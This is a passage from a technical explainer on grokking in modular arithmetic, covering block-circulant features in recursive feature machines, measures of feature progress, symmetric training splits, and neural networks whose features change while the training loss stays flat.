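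| **4** | u | v | t | s |

The two main diagonals, from corner to corner, are constant, but the other diagonals mix different values. Now put both the rows and the columns in the order 1, 2, 4, 3:

| | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | s | t | u | v |
| **2** | v | s | t | u |
| **4** | u | v | s | t |
| **3** | t | u | v | s |

The block is now circulant, although no value has changed. Zero has no logarithm, so its row and column stay where they are. Both contain only zeros in the learned matrices, because multiplying by zero always gives zero.

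The order of the rows and columns depends only on p and the generator g, not on the learned values. For p = 61, Mallinar and colleagues used powers of 2, and rearranging 60 rows and columns of unrelated numbers in this way would not produce stripes. They also prove that the choice of generator doesn't matter, since a block that is circulant in the order given by one generator is circulant in the order given by every other.

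Finding the rearrangement requires knowing some group theory. Mallinar and colleagues point out that the structure was "far from obvious a priori", and that features learned on other tasks may be just as regular but much harder to recognize. Someone who watched the multiplication matrix during training without thinking to rearrange it by logarithms would have seen little sign of progress.

### Measuring progress toward the final features

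Mallinar and colleagues use two numbers to track the features during training. One of them, circulant deviation, measures how far the block C is from being circulant. To calculate it, shift each row to the left so that every wrapped diagonal becomes a column: leave the top row alone, shift the next row by one place, the next by two, and so on. (The published definition says to shift to the right, but that lines up anti-diagonals.) Then apply the formula:

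D(C) = (sum of squared deviations from each column's mean) / (sum of all squared entries)

For the small circulant matrix above, every shifted row is (2, 0, 1). The columns are constant, so the deviation is 0. If the entry in the top left corner changes from 2 to 5, the calculation becomes:

| Row | After shifting |
|---|---|
| 5, 0, 1 | 5, 0, 1 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 2, 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 2, 0, 1 |

The left column now has a mean of 3, and its squared deviations are 4, 1 and 1. The other columns are still constant. The nine squared entries add up to 36, so the circulant deviation is 6/36, or about 0.17. For comparison, a 61 × 61 block of unrelated random numbers with a mean of zero would score about 0.98.

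A low score does not guarantee useful features, because a constant block and a block with a single stripe both score 0. If C is the identity matrix, for example, the stripe links (a, b) only to its mirror image (b, a) and provides no information about the other pairs with the same sum. The measure is specific to the task, and for multiplication and division it works only after the rearrangement.

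The other measure, AGOP alignment, makes no assumption about stripes. It is the cosine similarity between the current AGOP and the AGOP of the finished model:

ρ(Gₜ, G*) = (sum of products of matching entries) / (‖Gₜ‖ ‖G*‖)

Here ‖G‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if the matrices are the same apart from their scale. For the two 3 × 3 matrices above, it is 21/√(36 × 15), or about 0.90. AGOP alignment needs no rearrangement, because rearranging the entries of both matrices in the same way doesn't change it. But two matrices with large values on their main diagonals can have a high similarity regardless of their other entries, so the trend over time is more informative than the level.

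Both measures improved almost linearly in the early iterations of the RFM with the quadratic kernel, for all four operations modulo 61. During roughly the first ten iterations (eight, according to a figure caption in the paper), training loss was zero and test loss did not improve. By the end of training, circulant deviation was close to zero.

This is the main evidence that the jump in test performance follows a gradual change in the features. It rules out the RFM making no progress for eight or ten iterations and then finding the solution all at once. It also means that a steady change in the features can change predictions abruptly, though neither measure explains at what point this happens.

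Both are hindsight measures. Circulant deviation requires knowing what the solution looks like, and AGOP alignment requires having the finished model.

In Mallinar and colleagues' experiments with different amounts of training data, final AGOP alignment changed gradually, like the final test loss.

### Addition by multiplying waves

The stripes also connect RFMs with an algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had already reconstructed from the weights of a small transformer. Mallinar and colleagues call it the Fourier Multiplication Algorithm (FMA).

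It starts with the discrete Fourier transform, which replaces the one-hot code of a number a with p complex numbers. Apart from a constant factor of 1/√p, they are:

1, ωᵃ, ω²ᵃ, …, ω⁽ᵖ⁻¹⁾ᵃ

Here ω = exp(−2πi/p), which is a rotation by one p-th of a circle. As a increases, the entries rotate around the unit circle at different frequencies. Multiplying complex numbers adds their angles, so multiplying the matching entries for a and b gives the entries for a + b, ωᵏᵃ × ωᵏᵇ = ωᵏ⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾. Since ωᵖ = 1, sums that are equal modulo p have the same entries.

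For p = 3, the algorithm adds 1 and 2 as follows. The constant factors are left out, and ω³ = 1.

| Frequency | Entry for 1 | Entry for 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | ω | ω² | ω³ = 1 |
| 2 | ω² | ω⁴ | ω⁶ = 1 |

The algorithm then compares the products (1, 1, 1) with the transform of each possible answer. It multiplies each product by the complex conjugate of the matching entry (the same hand with its angle reversed), adds the results and divides by 3. The transform of 0 is (1, 1, 1), so its score is (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1. The transform of 1 is (1, ω, ω²), whose hands point in three directions 120 degrees apart and sum to zero, so its score is 0. The score for 2 is 0 for the same reason. The output is therefore 1 0 0, the one-hot code for zero, the correct answer to 1 + 2 modulo 3.

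Circulant matrices fit this algorithm because they never mix waves of different frequencies. *From Approximation to Emergence* states that shifting a wave of one frequency by c places only multiplies it by a constant. A circulant matrix is a weighted sum of shifts, so it also multiplies each wave by a constant. In other words, the Fourier transform diagonalizes every circulant matrix.

A kernel machine with block-circulant features therefore compares numbers one frequency at a time, as if its inputs were the Fourier transforms of the numbers' one-hot codes. Mallinar and colleagues conjecture that this is why RFMs can learn modular arithmetic from part of the table.

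### What Theorem 5.1 proves

Mallinar and colleagues support the connection with a theorem about subtraction, Theorem 5.1. Let S be the circulant matrix that shifts by one place, with a single 1 in each row. For each possible answer ℓ, the theorem uses a separate quadratic-kernel machine with a fixed feature matrix:

M_ℓ has zeros in its diagonal blocks, S^ℓ in the top right and (S^ℓ)ᵀ in the bottom left.

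Each machine is trained on all p² pairs and fits its labels exactly. By the theorem, the machines together are equivalent to the FMA for subtraction. Reversing the order of the rows in S^ℓ gives a version for addition, and the discrete logarithm extends the result to multiplication and division.

The theorem's conditions are far from those of the experiments. Its training set is the entire table, so there are no unseen pairs to predict. It uses p feature matrices, one for each answer, whereas an RFM must use a single matrix for all of them. It covers only the quadratic kernel. Most importantly, it takes the feature matrices as given and does not prove that an RFM would find them.

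Another problem with using the theorem to explain why the features help is that they make a difference only when some of the table is missing, a case the theorem doesn't cover. M_ℓ turns the one-hot code of a pair (c, d) into that of the pair (d − ℓ, c + ℓ). When (c, d) runs through the whole table, so does the new pair. With the complete table, a quadratic-kernel machine fitted with M_ℓ therefore uses a weighted sum of the same p² similarity functions as a standard machine with no learned features. Only one such sum fits all the labels, so the two machines make identical predictions.

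The theorem thus links circulant matrices to the FMA mathematically but doesn't explain how RFMs generalize. Mallinar and colleagues are fairly careful about this. In the abstract of their 2025 conference paper, they claim "theoretical evidence" that RFMs use their features to carry out the algorithm, although in the abstract of an earlier workshop version they said outright that the features "implement" it.

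At least one later paper, *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, cites Theorem 5.1 as a proof that RFMs with Gaussian and quadratic kernels learn block-circulant features, but Mallinar and colleagues' evidence for this comes from experiments. *Breaking Data Symmetry* adds more experimental evidence and leaves the proofs to future work.

*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026), a more recent theoretical paper on grokking in modular addition, also analyzes its kernels in terms of Fourier frequencies.

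### A simpler solution that RFMs do not learn

The FMA as described above uses every frequency, but one is enough to identify the right answer. Mallinar and colleagues construct a solution that places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. Each position has two coordinates, so a pair of numbers has four. The model multiplies the two positions as complex numbers, which adds their angles, and outputs the answer closest to the result. Its output depends on only four directions in the 122-dimensional input, so its AGOP has rank 4.

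The features that the RFMs learned were not low-rank, and neither were those of the two-layer neural networks that Mallinar and colleagues trained on the same tasks. Grokking on these tasks therefore does not seem to be the discovery of a few important directions. That explanation would better fit the well-studied problem of filling in a table with a low-rank pattern, which linear RFMs can provably solve.

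Part of the reason may be that the model has to output exactly 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others, not just rank the correct answer first. With a single frequency and p = 61, if the correct answer scores 1, the answers on either side of it score cos(2π/61), or about 0.995. Separating them requires a very sharp final step. A quadratic-kernel machine can't produce one because its outputs contain nothing more complicated than products of two input entries, so it needs nearly all the frequencies to match the labels across the whole table. This argument doesn't apply to the Gaussian kernel, which can produce more complicated functions.

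Mallinar and colleagues mention a similar result for parity, the even-or-odd task. Parity can also be solved using a single direction, but earlier theoretical work found that the solutions with the smallest norm all use several.

Other models settle on a few frequencies. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) examined recurrent networks, which process their input one step at a time, trained on modular addition. In the network it analyzed, the output weights had a low-rank structure, and each consecutive pair of leading directions matched one frequency. For two of the frequencies, waves in a + b fitted the network's internal values with relative errors of about 0.7% and 0.5%. Recurrent networks and RFMs can therefore both use Fourier structure to add, but a measure based on a small number of dominant directions might detect progress in the network and miss it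 in the RFM.

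## Experiments that supply the features or prevent them from forming

Stripes form in an RFM's feature matrix M before its test accuracy rises, but this does not show that the stripes cause the rise. Some change in M must cause it, but the scale of M and the balance between its blocks can change along with the stripes, and we cannot tell from watching a run which of these changes matters.

*Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) reports that networks generalize at about the time their predictions begin to respect the symmetries of the task, which it measures by comparing predictions on related inputs such as (a, b) and (b, a). But a model that answers every question correctly and confidently must give the same prediction for both, so this measure would improve along with test accuracy whatever caused the network to generalize.

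Measuring how much a model's features change does not show how useful they are for generalization. Göring, London and colleagues argue in *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* that existing theories mostly measure the strength of feature learning rather than the quality of the features. A better test is to give a model certain features, or prevent it from learning them, and see whether it generalizes.

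### Random stripes

Mallinar and colleagues built a feature matrix without using any training data. To make the off-diagonal block C for arithmetic modulo 61, they drew 61 random numbers between 0 and 1 as its first column and shifted that column by one place at a time to fill in the others. The diagonal blocks were the identity matrix with 1/61 subtracted from every entry. They then multiplied the one-hot inputs by the fourth root of the whole matrix and trained an ordinary Gaussian kernel machine on the result. (The fourth root matches the way an RFM transforms its inputs by its AGOP. Taken literally, the recipe needs some adjustment, since the matrix has a negative eigenvalue and therefore no real fourth root.)

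On both addition and multiplication, the kernel machine with random stripes outperformed an RFM that had to learn its features. For multiplication, the researchers arranged the stripes by discrete logarithm. Stripes along the anti-diagonals also worked.

An ordinary kernel machine fits its data once, so its performance doesn't jump after a delay. It generalizes to the test set with striped inputs but fails with plain one-hot inputs. Its training loss is zero in both cases, so the difference must come from the features. Pasternak's transplant of features from a neural network into a kernel machine supports the same conclusion, but those features came from training. In the striped inputs, only the layout of the stripes is related to arithmetic.

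That layout contains a lot of knowledge about the task, though. Only the heights of the stripes are random, and whoever arranges them has to know that the task is addition or, for multiplication, know about discrete logarithms. The experiment shows what an RFM needs to find, but it doesn't measure how hard that is to find.

In a second experiment, on addition modulo 97, Mallinar and colleagues ran a standard RFM, saved its feature matrix at every iteration, and made a copy of each matrix with the circulant structure enforced. To make each copy, they equalized the scale of the rows and columns, replaced the diagonal blocks with the standard ones described above, and rebuilt C as an exact circulant matrix from its first column. They then refitted the kernel machine with each copy and tested it. The machines that used the copies had a lower test loss than those that used the originals, and they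 reached high accuracy at an earlier iteration.

Mallinar and colleagues describe this as accelerating grokking, but they did not feed the copies back into the run, so the RFM itself learned no faster. The improvement could come from the circulant structure they imposed, rather than from a usable solution hidden under noise in the early matrices. Random stripes were enough in the first experiment, so a circulant block built from a column of noise might also generalize. A useful control would be to build the copies from random columns of the same size.

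*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026), which studied neural networks trained on modular addition, raises the same question. It extracted the phases of the waves in a network's weights and used them to build idealized models. Networks trained with heavy label noise had only 0.40% accuracy, but the idealized models built from them had 95.8%. The paper concludes that grokking "sharpens" an algorithm that is already present. However, the idealized models take only the phases from the trained network, not the shape of the waves.

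### Supplying features to neural networks

Mallinar and colleagues gave the same kind of transformed inputs to neural networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, and trained them on only 17.5% of the table modulo 61, or about 650 pairs. With random circulant features, the networks reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred passes through the training data, soon after fitting it. Networks with plain one-hot inputs did not reach 100% within 3,000 passes.

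This is good evidence that finding the features accounts for most of the delay in these networks. It does not show whether the plain networks were just slow or would never have generalized from so few pairs. The comparison also does not show how much of the benefit comes from the stripes and how much simply from mixing the input entries. Multiplying the inputs by a random matrix without stripes would separate the two effects.

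A model given the features it needs can still fail to generalize if it also has many irrelevant ones. In *Structured Features Overfit Where Random Features Grok*, Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026) trained a linear model to subtract two numbers modulo 97, using fixed waves in those numbers as features. Only one wave is needed for the correct answer, and every run included it. With 1,089 waves, the model reached 100% test accuracy. With 4,225 waves and the same weight decay, its best test accuracy was 18.5%, and it never improved late in training. The extra waves were irrelevant to the task, but the model could use them to fit its 3,763 training pairs.

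### Penalizing the AGOP

Weight decay is another possible explanation for late generalization. Nanda and colleagues found that their transformers did not grok modular addition without weight decay or another form of regularization. Mallinar and colleagues asked whether penalizing the AGOP could replace weight decay.

The researchers penalized the trace of the AGOP (the sum of its diagonal entries), which is large when the model's outputs are very sensitive to its inputs. Weight decay on the first layer also penalizes a trace, that of W₁ᵀW₁, where W₁ is the first-layer weight matrix. Earlier work had proposed that W₁ᵀW₁ is proportional to a power of the AGOP in trained networks, so the researchers expected the two penalties to have similar effects.

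Networks with 512 hidden units, trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 61 with plain stochastic gradient descent, did not reach 100% test accuracy without regularization. With either weight decay or the AGOP penalty, they grokked and reached 100%.

Mallinar and colleagues take this as further evidence that networks learn features through the AGOP. It is weaker evidence than the transformed inputs, because the penalty affects every layer and may also shrink the weights. The result does show that this network can grok without an explicit penalty on the weights. This is consistent with the account of Nanda and colleagues, who had allowed for other forms of regularization.

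Regularization can also change when a network generalizes, even if it would have generalized anyway. In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026), a method called GrokAlign reduced the average time to generalization on a task based on the exclusive-or function from 148 passes through the data to 97. All ten runs without GrokAlign also generalized.

### A training set that is too symmetric

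In *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, Marcel Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin instead left the RFM unchanged and chose training sets that prevented the full pattern of stripes from forming.

Their method relies on the symmetries of addition that correspond to the stripes. Each one swaps the two numbers and then moves some amount k from one to the other, which leaves the sum unchanged. The researchers call it a reflection:

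(a, b) → (b − k, a + k)

Each value of k gives one reflection, and k = 0 gives the plain swap. The p reflections and the p shifts, which move k without the swap, together form the symmetry group of addition modulo p. This group has the same structure as the rotations and reflections of a regular polygon with p corners.

Every reflection leaves some pairs unchanged. For example, the swap leaves (5, 5) unchanged, and the reflection with k = 4 turns (5, 9) into (9 − 4, 5 + 4), which is (5, 9) again. Each pair is unchanged under exactly one reflection and has a different partner under each of the others.

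Tomàs and colleagues trained RFMs on the addition table modulo 61, leaving out the 61 pairs of the form (a, a). The training set contained 3,660 of the 3,721 pairs, or more than 98%, and is unchanged if the two numbers in every pair are swapped. Test accuracy on the missing pairs was 0%.

The researchers then moved randomly chosen pairs from the training set to the test set. With the Gaussian kernel, moving a single pair raised test accuracy to 98%. The table below gives their results for both kernels. For multiplication, they started by leaving out the pairs (a, 35a), which stay in place under one of that operation's reflections. The last column gives the calculated accuracy if the model got all the moved pairs right and all the original test pairs wrong.

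| Kernel and operation | Pairs moved | Test accuracy | If only the moved pairs were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, addition | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| | 1 | 98% | 2% |
| Quadratic, addition | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| | 100 | 62% | 62% |
| | 200 | 91% | 77% |
| Gaussian, multiplication | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| | 10 | 13% | 14% |
| | 20 | 98% | 25% |
| Quadratic, multiplication | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| | 100 | 65% | 63% |
| | 200 | 97% | 77% |

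The last column matters because the pairs moved to the test set are easy. If (5, 9) moves, (9, 5) usually remains in the training set, and a model that has learned only that swapping the numbers doesn't change the result can copy the answer from (9, 5). The 62% for the quadratic kernel and the 13% for the Gaussian kernel on multiplication may therefore reflect no progress on the original test pairs. The moved pairs alone cannot explain the results of 91% and above.

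Two controls show that the number of training examples does not determine test accuracy. In one, with p = 53, the researchers moved pairs (a, b) out of the training set together with their mirror images (b, a). Test accuracy stayed near zero for both kernels, however many pairs they moved. In the other, moving some of the (a, a) pairs back into the training set did not help either. Even a Gaussian-kernel RFM trained on every pair except one gets that pair wrong, because any single pair stays in place under some reflection. When the researchers left out two pairs, the model succeeded only if no single reflection left both in place. By this rule, it should fail on (3, 3) and (7, 7) but succeed on (3, 3) and (7, 9).

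### One stripe instead of many

The features of the failed models explain much of this. When Tomàs and colleagues left out the (a, a) pairs, the learned block C had only one prominent stripe, along its main diagonal. Leaving out the pairs for a different reflection moved the stripe to the corresponding place. The counting argument for stripe heights predicts this pattern. Without the (a, a) pairs, the stripe for a difference of zero has no training pairs and each of the others has 61, so only one stripe differs from the rest.

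A stripe there links each pair only to its mirror image, so it does not help with (a, a), which is its own mirror image.

An RFM has no random starting weights, so it cannot break this symmetry by itself. If swapping the numbers leaves the training set unchanged, it also leaves every fitted model and every AGOP unchanged, so C always equals Cᵀ and stripes on opposite sides of the main diagonal have equal heights. Moving one pair out of the training set removes this constraint, unless its mirror image moves too. The constraint doesn't prove that the model must fail, because a block can satisfy C = Cᵀ and still have many different stripes.

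To test the role of the features directly, Tomàs and colleagues started a new RFM from the features of a failed model. They trained it on a random half of the addition table modulo 29, which is normally enough for an RFM to learn addition. The new RFM fitted its training data but never learned to add. It answered a test pair correctly if the pair's mirror image was in the training set and incorrectly otherwise.

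The researchers could therefore use only the model's starting features and the list of training pairs to predict which hidden cells it would get right, but not when. The rule was correct for every test pair, and it held for all 29 reflections, for subtraction as well as addition.

Starting features can also let a model succeed on a split where it would otherwise fail. Tomàs and colleagues left out the pairs that stay in place when k = 10 but started from features that encoded the plain swap. Test accuracy was 100% instead of 0%. When they removed the mirror images of some test pairs from the training set, the model got those test pairs wrong, and when they removed all the mirror images, it got every test pair wrong. The model therefore reached 100% because its starting features encoded one symmetry of addition and the training set contained the mirror images of the test pairs.

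### The same training loss with and without a jump

The RFM fits its training data exactly in all of these splits, so its training loss is zero whether it goes on to generalize, never generalizes, or learns only to copy answers from mirror images. In the clearest case, two training sets that differ by a single pair lead to 0% and 98% test accuracy. The training loss therefore cannot predict whether or when test accuracy will jump.

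The training data are more informative. Someone who knew the symmetries of addition could have predicted the failures by checking the training set, without running the RFM. But an RFM can also fail when the split is not symmetric. In Tomàs and colleagues' own results for multiplication, moving ten random pairs broke the symmetry but left the Gaussian kernel at 13%. This contradicts their statement that an RFM fails on modular arithmetic "only" when the split is symmetric. RFMs can also fail on random splits that contain too little of the table.

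A related experiment suggests that symmetric splits also hinder grokking in neural networks. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, trained a two-layer transformer on half of the addition table modulo 97. The network grokked when the half was random, but in ten runs with different splits and random seeds, it did not grok when they kept (a, b) and (b, a) on the same side of the split. The training set size, network and training settings were the same. Grokking gradually returned as the researchers reduced the share of mirrored pairs kept together from 100% towards 70%. In a random split, the share is about 50%.

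The transformer has random starting weights, so the argument about C and Cᵀ does not apply to it. Tian and colleagues suggest that mirrored pairs carry less information, because (b, a) adds little once a model has learned (a, b). If (a, b) and (b, a) count as one sum, a random half of the table covers about 3,500 of the 4,753 distinct sums, while the symmetric half covers only about 2,400. Smaller training sets can sharply lengthen the delay, so the transformer might still have generalized with more training.

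Training loss was a poor predictor here too. Earlier work had associated grokking with sudden spikes in the training loss, known as slingshots. Tian and colleagues saw these spikes both in the runs that grokked and in those that did not.

None of these interventions explains why the jump is sharp. Random stripes give the model a complete pattern, and the symmetric splits prevent one from forming, so neither shows how test accuracy depends on a partly formed pattern. Mixing plain and striped features in different proportions would measure this dependence. If accuracy stayed near zero up to a certain proportion and then rose steeply, a gradual change in the features would be enough to produce the jump.

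It is also unclear how far the findings about symmetry extend beyond arithmetic. In modular addition, a symmetry connects any two pairs with the same answer, so a model that has learned all the symmetries has learned the task. Tomàs and colleagues found the same pattern in a more general kind of addition, in which each input is a pair of remainders. But they point out that in most datasets, symmetries don't connect all the examples that share an answer. No simple rule turns one person's handwritten 7 into another's, for example, so such a task may have no equivalent of the symmetric split to test.

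## Neural networks whose features change while the training loss is flat

An RFM learns new features while its training loss is exactly zero. A neural network trained by gradient descent cannot do this because it needs some loss to train, as Mallinar and colleagues point out. At zero loss, weight decay would still shrink the weights, but this would normally change the outputs and push the loss above zero.

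The nearest equivalent in a network is a training loss that stays roughly constant and positive while the features change. This is possible because many different sets of weights give the same average loss over the training set. But feature learning is less cleanly separated from the training loss than in an RFM, because small changes in the loss may still help predict when a transition occurs.

### Features that form before test performance improves

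In an early example from 2023, Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which it did by combining waves of only five frequencies. They then computed two extra losses at earlier checkpoints, one with only these key frequencies left in the network's outputs and one with them removed. They found from these losses that the circuit (the part of the network that adds in this way) was already growing while the training loss was nearly flat and test accuracy had not yet risen. In their account, test accuracy jumped later, as weight decay removed what the network had memorized.

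Another of their measures, the Gini coefficient, shows how strongly the weights concentrate on a few frequencies. It also rose before test loss and test accuracy improved. All of these are hindsight measures, because they rely on knowing how the finished model solves the task.

Mallinar and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, each of which squares its input. They trained the networks on half of each table modulo 61, with squared loss and weight decay. The first-layer feature matrix W₁ᵀW₁ developed the same block-circulant structure as an RFM's feature matrix, although the stripes for multiplication and division again appeared only after rearranging the rows and columns. It also closely matched the square root of the network's own AGOP:

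| Operation | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Addition | 0.955 |
| Subtraction | 0.942 |
| Multiplication | 0.924 |
| Division | 0.929 |

These correlations come from trained networks, so they show that networks and RFMs end up with similar features, but not whether they acquire them in the same way. In measurements taken during training, AGOP alignment improved almost linearly from the start for all four operations. Circulant deviation, which measures how far the features are from perfect stripes, fell early for multiplication and division but only after a delay for addition and subtraction. For 5 to 10 passes through the training data, or roughly 300 to 600 weight updates, the features moved toward their final form while the test loss stayed high.

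However, Mallinar and colleagues note that the training loss was falling gradually the whole time. The experiment shows that features can improve before test performance does, but it does not separate feature learning from progress on the training set.

### Steps of a fixed length

In the October 2026 preprint *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Akash Kumar and Karthik Sankaranarayanan tried to keep the training loss itself flat. They used cross-entropy, which can stay well above zero even when the network classifies every training pair correctly.

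They also changed the way the network updates its weights. In ordinary gradient descent, a smaller gradient means a smaller step. Here, every step has the same length, however small the gradient is:

W ← (1 − η_W λ_W) W + η_W × polar(F)

V ← (1 − η_V λ_V) V + η_V × G / ‖G‖

W contains the weights of the hidden layer and V those of the output layer. F and G are the directions in which changing W and V would reduce the training loss fastest. Each η sets the step size, and each λ sets the strength of weight decay.

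Dividing G by its own size gives it a length of 1. The polar step also has a length of 1, but it moves the same distance in each independent direction of the gradient. Suppose F consists of two such directions with strengths 3 and 0.03. Dividing by the overall size would keep the ratio of 100 to 1, so nearly the whole step would go in the stronger direction. The polar step moves about 0.71 in each, so directions that barely affect the loss get as much movement as those that affect it most. Muon, a recent optimizer, uses a similar update, and other researchers have reported that it shortens the delay in grokking.

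With fixed steps, weight decay also limits the size of the weights. The output layer cannot settle at a norm above 1/λ_V, because at that size weight decay removes as much in each update as the step can add. In the main experiment λ_V was 0.2, which gives a limit of 5, and the norm stayed between 4.997 and 5.000 throughout the period the researchers examined. The network could no longer lower its loss by making the output weights larger, which is how networks usually become more confident once they get every training answer right.

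Fixed steps do not guarantee a flat loss or useful features. They only ensure that the weights keep moving when the gradient is small.

### The Fourier fraction and the train-only refit

The researchers used two measures to find out what the hidden layer had learned. The first, the Fourier fraction, is the share of the hidden units' activity that depends only on the sum of the two numbers. To compute it, run all p² pairs through the network and record the response of every hidden unit. Then divide the variation between different sums by the total variation:

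Fourier fraction = (squared deviations of each sum's average response from the overall average) / (squared deviations of all responses from the overall average)

Both parts are totals over all pairs and all hidden units. For p = 3, a unit that responds only when a = 0 scores 0, because each possible sum includes exactly one such pair, which makes all the averages equal. A unit that responds whenever a + b = 0 scores 1, and one that responds only to the pair (0, 0) scores 1/4.

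A random pattern of responses has a Fourier fraction of 1/(p + 1) on average, or about 0.03 for p = 31. A network can solve the task without its Fourier fraction approaching 1. For one kind of network with squaring units, the solution with the largest possible margin (the gap between the right answer's score and the highest score of any wrong answer) has a Fourier fraction of only 0.4, because squaring also produces waves that do not depend on the sum.

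The Fourier fraction is another hindsight measure, since it relies on knowing that the answer depends on a + b. It can also rise without the network learning any new features, if activity unrelated to the sum shrinks.

The train-only refit asks whether the features are already good enough to predict unseen pairs. At a given point in training, take the hidden units' responses to the n training pairs, H, and fit a new output layer B that minimizes:

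‖HB − T‖² + τ‖B‖²

T contains the correct one-hot outputs with 1/p subtracted from each entry, and the penalty τ is 0.001n. The researchers then tested the new output layer on the test pairs but never put it into the network, so it did not affect training. If the new output layer gives correct outputs for test pairs that the network gets wrong, the hidden layer already contains usable features and the network's own output layer is not yet using them well.

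Unlike the Fourier fraction, the refit requires no knowledge of modular arithmetic, but scoring it requires some labelled test pairs. A change in the refit's accuracy may also come partly from the scale of the features, because a fixed penalty has more effect when all the features shrink by the same factor.

### Twenty runs at a nearly constant loss

The main experiment used addition modulo 31 and a network with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. The researchers ran it 20 times, each time with new random starting weights and a new random split into 768 training pairs and 193 test pairs.

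The researchers had to search for settings that worked. They found none in a first search of 96 runs at p = 17, but found some in a second search of 48 runs at p = 23 and p = 31. They used a rule based on test accuracy to select both the settings and the period to examine, updates 4,500 to 12,000. They fixed both choices before drawing the 20 new runs, so these runs fairly test the selected settings, but not settings in general.

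The runs were remarkably alike:

| Update | Event, with the range across the 20 runs |
|---|---|
| 203–796 | The network first classifies every training pair correctly |
| 1,801–1,926 | Training loss reaches an early low of 0.79–0.85 |
| 4,500 | Training loss has risen to 1.46–1.50, and test accuracy is zero |
| 6,500 | The refit first records a test accuracy of 90% |
| 9,631–11,665 | The network first reaches a test accuracy of 90% |
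| 12,000 | Test accuracy is 91.7–98.4% |

Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, the highest training loss in each run was only 6.33–7.81% above the lowest, and the network got every training pair right at every update. A loss of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of about 22% for the correct answer, which is still the highest of the 31 probabilities. The Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.12.

The refit reached 90% accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network did. The researchers ran the refit only every 500 updates, so the exact moment is uncertain, but the gap is much larger than that uncertainty. In these runs, the hidden layer supported accurate predictions well before the network made them.

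The Fourier fraction rose mainly because the network suppressed other, unhelpful activity. The total variation in the hidden units fell to about a fifth of its value at update 4,500, while the part that depended on the sum grew by 22–31%.

The training loss changed by 6–8% in this period, which may be too much to count as flat. It rose, peaked and then fell by 1.5–3.4% while the network's test accuracy climbed from 10% to 90%. Test accuracy stayed below 6% as long as the loss was rising, so someone who knew to look for the peak might have had some warning of the jump.

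Two further tests, at p = 23, suggest that the peak is not a reliable signal. The researchers registered the settings, the period and the pass mark in advance. The first test required 18 of 20 runs to reach 90% test accuracy before the smoothed training loss fell more than 0.5% below its highest value so far. Only 10 did. The second test lowered the accuracy threshold to 50%, and all 20 new runs reached it under the same condition. As their test accuracy rose from at most 1.9% to 50%, their training loss had a net increase of 3.8–5.9%. Half of the rise in accuracy therefore happened before the loss began to fall noticeably.

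The runs at p = 31 also failed a stricter test, which required the network to keep every training pair correct once it had fitted them all. In every run, the network later got a few pairs wrong for a while. This happened long before update 4,500, so it does not affect the conclusions about the flat period.

### Two theorems with constructed starting points

*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* also proves that test accuracy can jump while the training loss stays flat under the same kind of update, without weight decay on the output layer. Both proofs start from specially constructed weights.

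In the first theorem, the training set consists of all pairs for which b − a is a nonzero square modulo p. Modulo 7, for example, the nonzero squares are 1, 2 and 4, so (0, 2) is a training pair and (0, 3) is a test pair. This puts just under half of the table in the training set. The prime p must be at least 101, and the network needs at least p(p² + 3)/2 hidden units, which is 515,302 for p = 101. The construction divides the active units into three groups:

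- Core units give the right answer to every training pair, but only by a small margin.
- Helper units have no connection to the output, and their activity is unrelated to the sum.
- Query units respond only to test pairs, where they push the network toward wrong answers.

The researchers first analyze a simplified run with a fixed output layer. Weight decay shrinks the helper and query units, but neither group affects the training outputs. Training accuracy therefore stays at 100%, and the training loss stays within 0.0201 of log p, its value when the network gives every answer the same probability. On the test pairs, the push toward wrong answers weakens until the core units outweigh it, and test accuracy goes from zero to 100%. As the helper units shrink, the Fourier fraction rises by more than 0.0998. The researchers then prove that the same happens when both layers train, if the output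 layer takes small enough steps.

The theorem shows that such a run is possible, but the network's core units can already add at the start, so the network does not learn addition during the plateau. Training instead removes the activity that was hiding this ability.

The second theorem uses a random training set that includes each pair with a probability of 4/5. The researchers choose a level for the training loss, which can be as close to zero as they like, and an update J at which the network is to generalize. For a large enough prime, with a probability of at least 1 − 2/√p over the choice of training set, there are starting weights for which:

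- the training loss stays within 5% of the chosen level, and every training pair stays correct
- the network's test accuracy is near zero before update J and near 100% at update J
- the refit is accurate on test pairs from the first update onward
- the Fourier fraction rises at every update, although it remains small.

J affects the starting weights and the step sizes, but the guarantee about the training loss is the same for every J. The approximate level of the loss therefore can't be used to predict when the network will generalize. The theorem does not show whether small changes in the loss within the 5% band could be used to predict it.

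This construction needs p²(p − 1)² hidden units, or about 102 million for p = 101, and the theorem gives no minimum size for the prime. The starting weights also depend on the training data. The network's initial features can already express any function of the two numbers, so the refit improves because the balance between the features changes, not because the network gains new ones.

Neither theorem shows that training from ordinary random weights leads to such a starting point. The researchers tried the first theorem's training set at p = 101 with random weights and only 512 hidden units. With the smaller of the two output-layer steps they studied in detail, the training loss varied by at most 0.05% while the refit's test accuracy rose from 10% to 90%. But this was a different kind of plateau, because the network still gave all 101 answers similar probabilities, and it misclassified 16–24%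 of the training pairs when the refit reached 10% test accuracy. The network's own test accuracy stayed at zero during the refit's rise and reached only 25–47% by the end of the run.

### Where the recipe stops working

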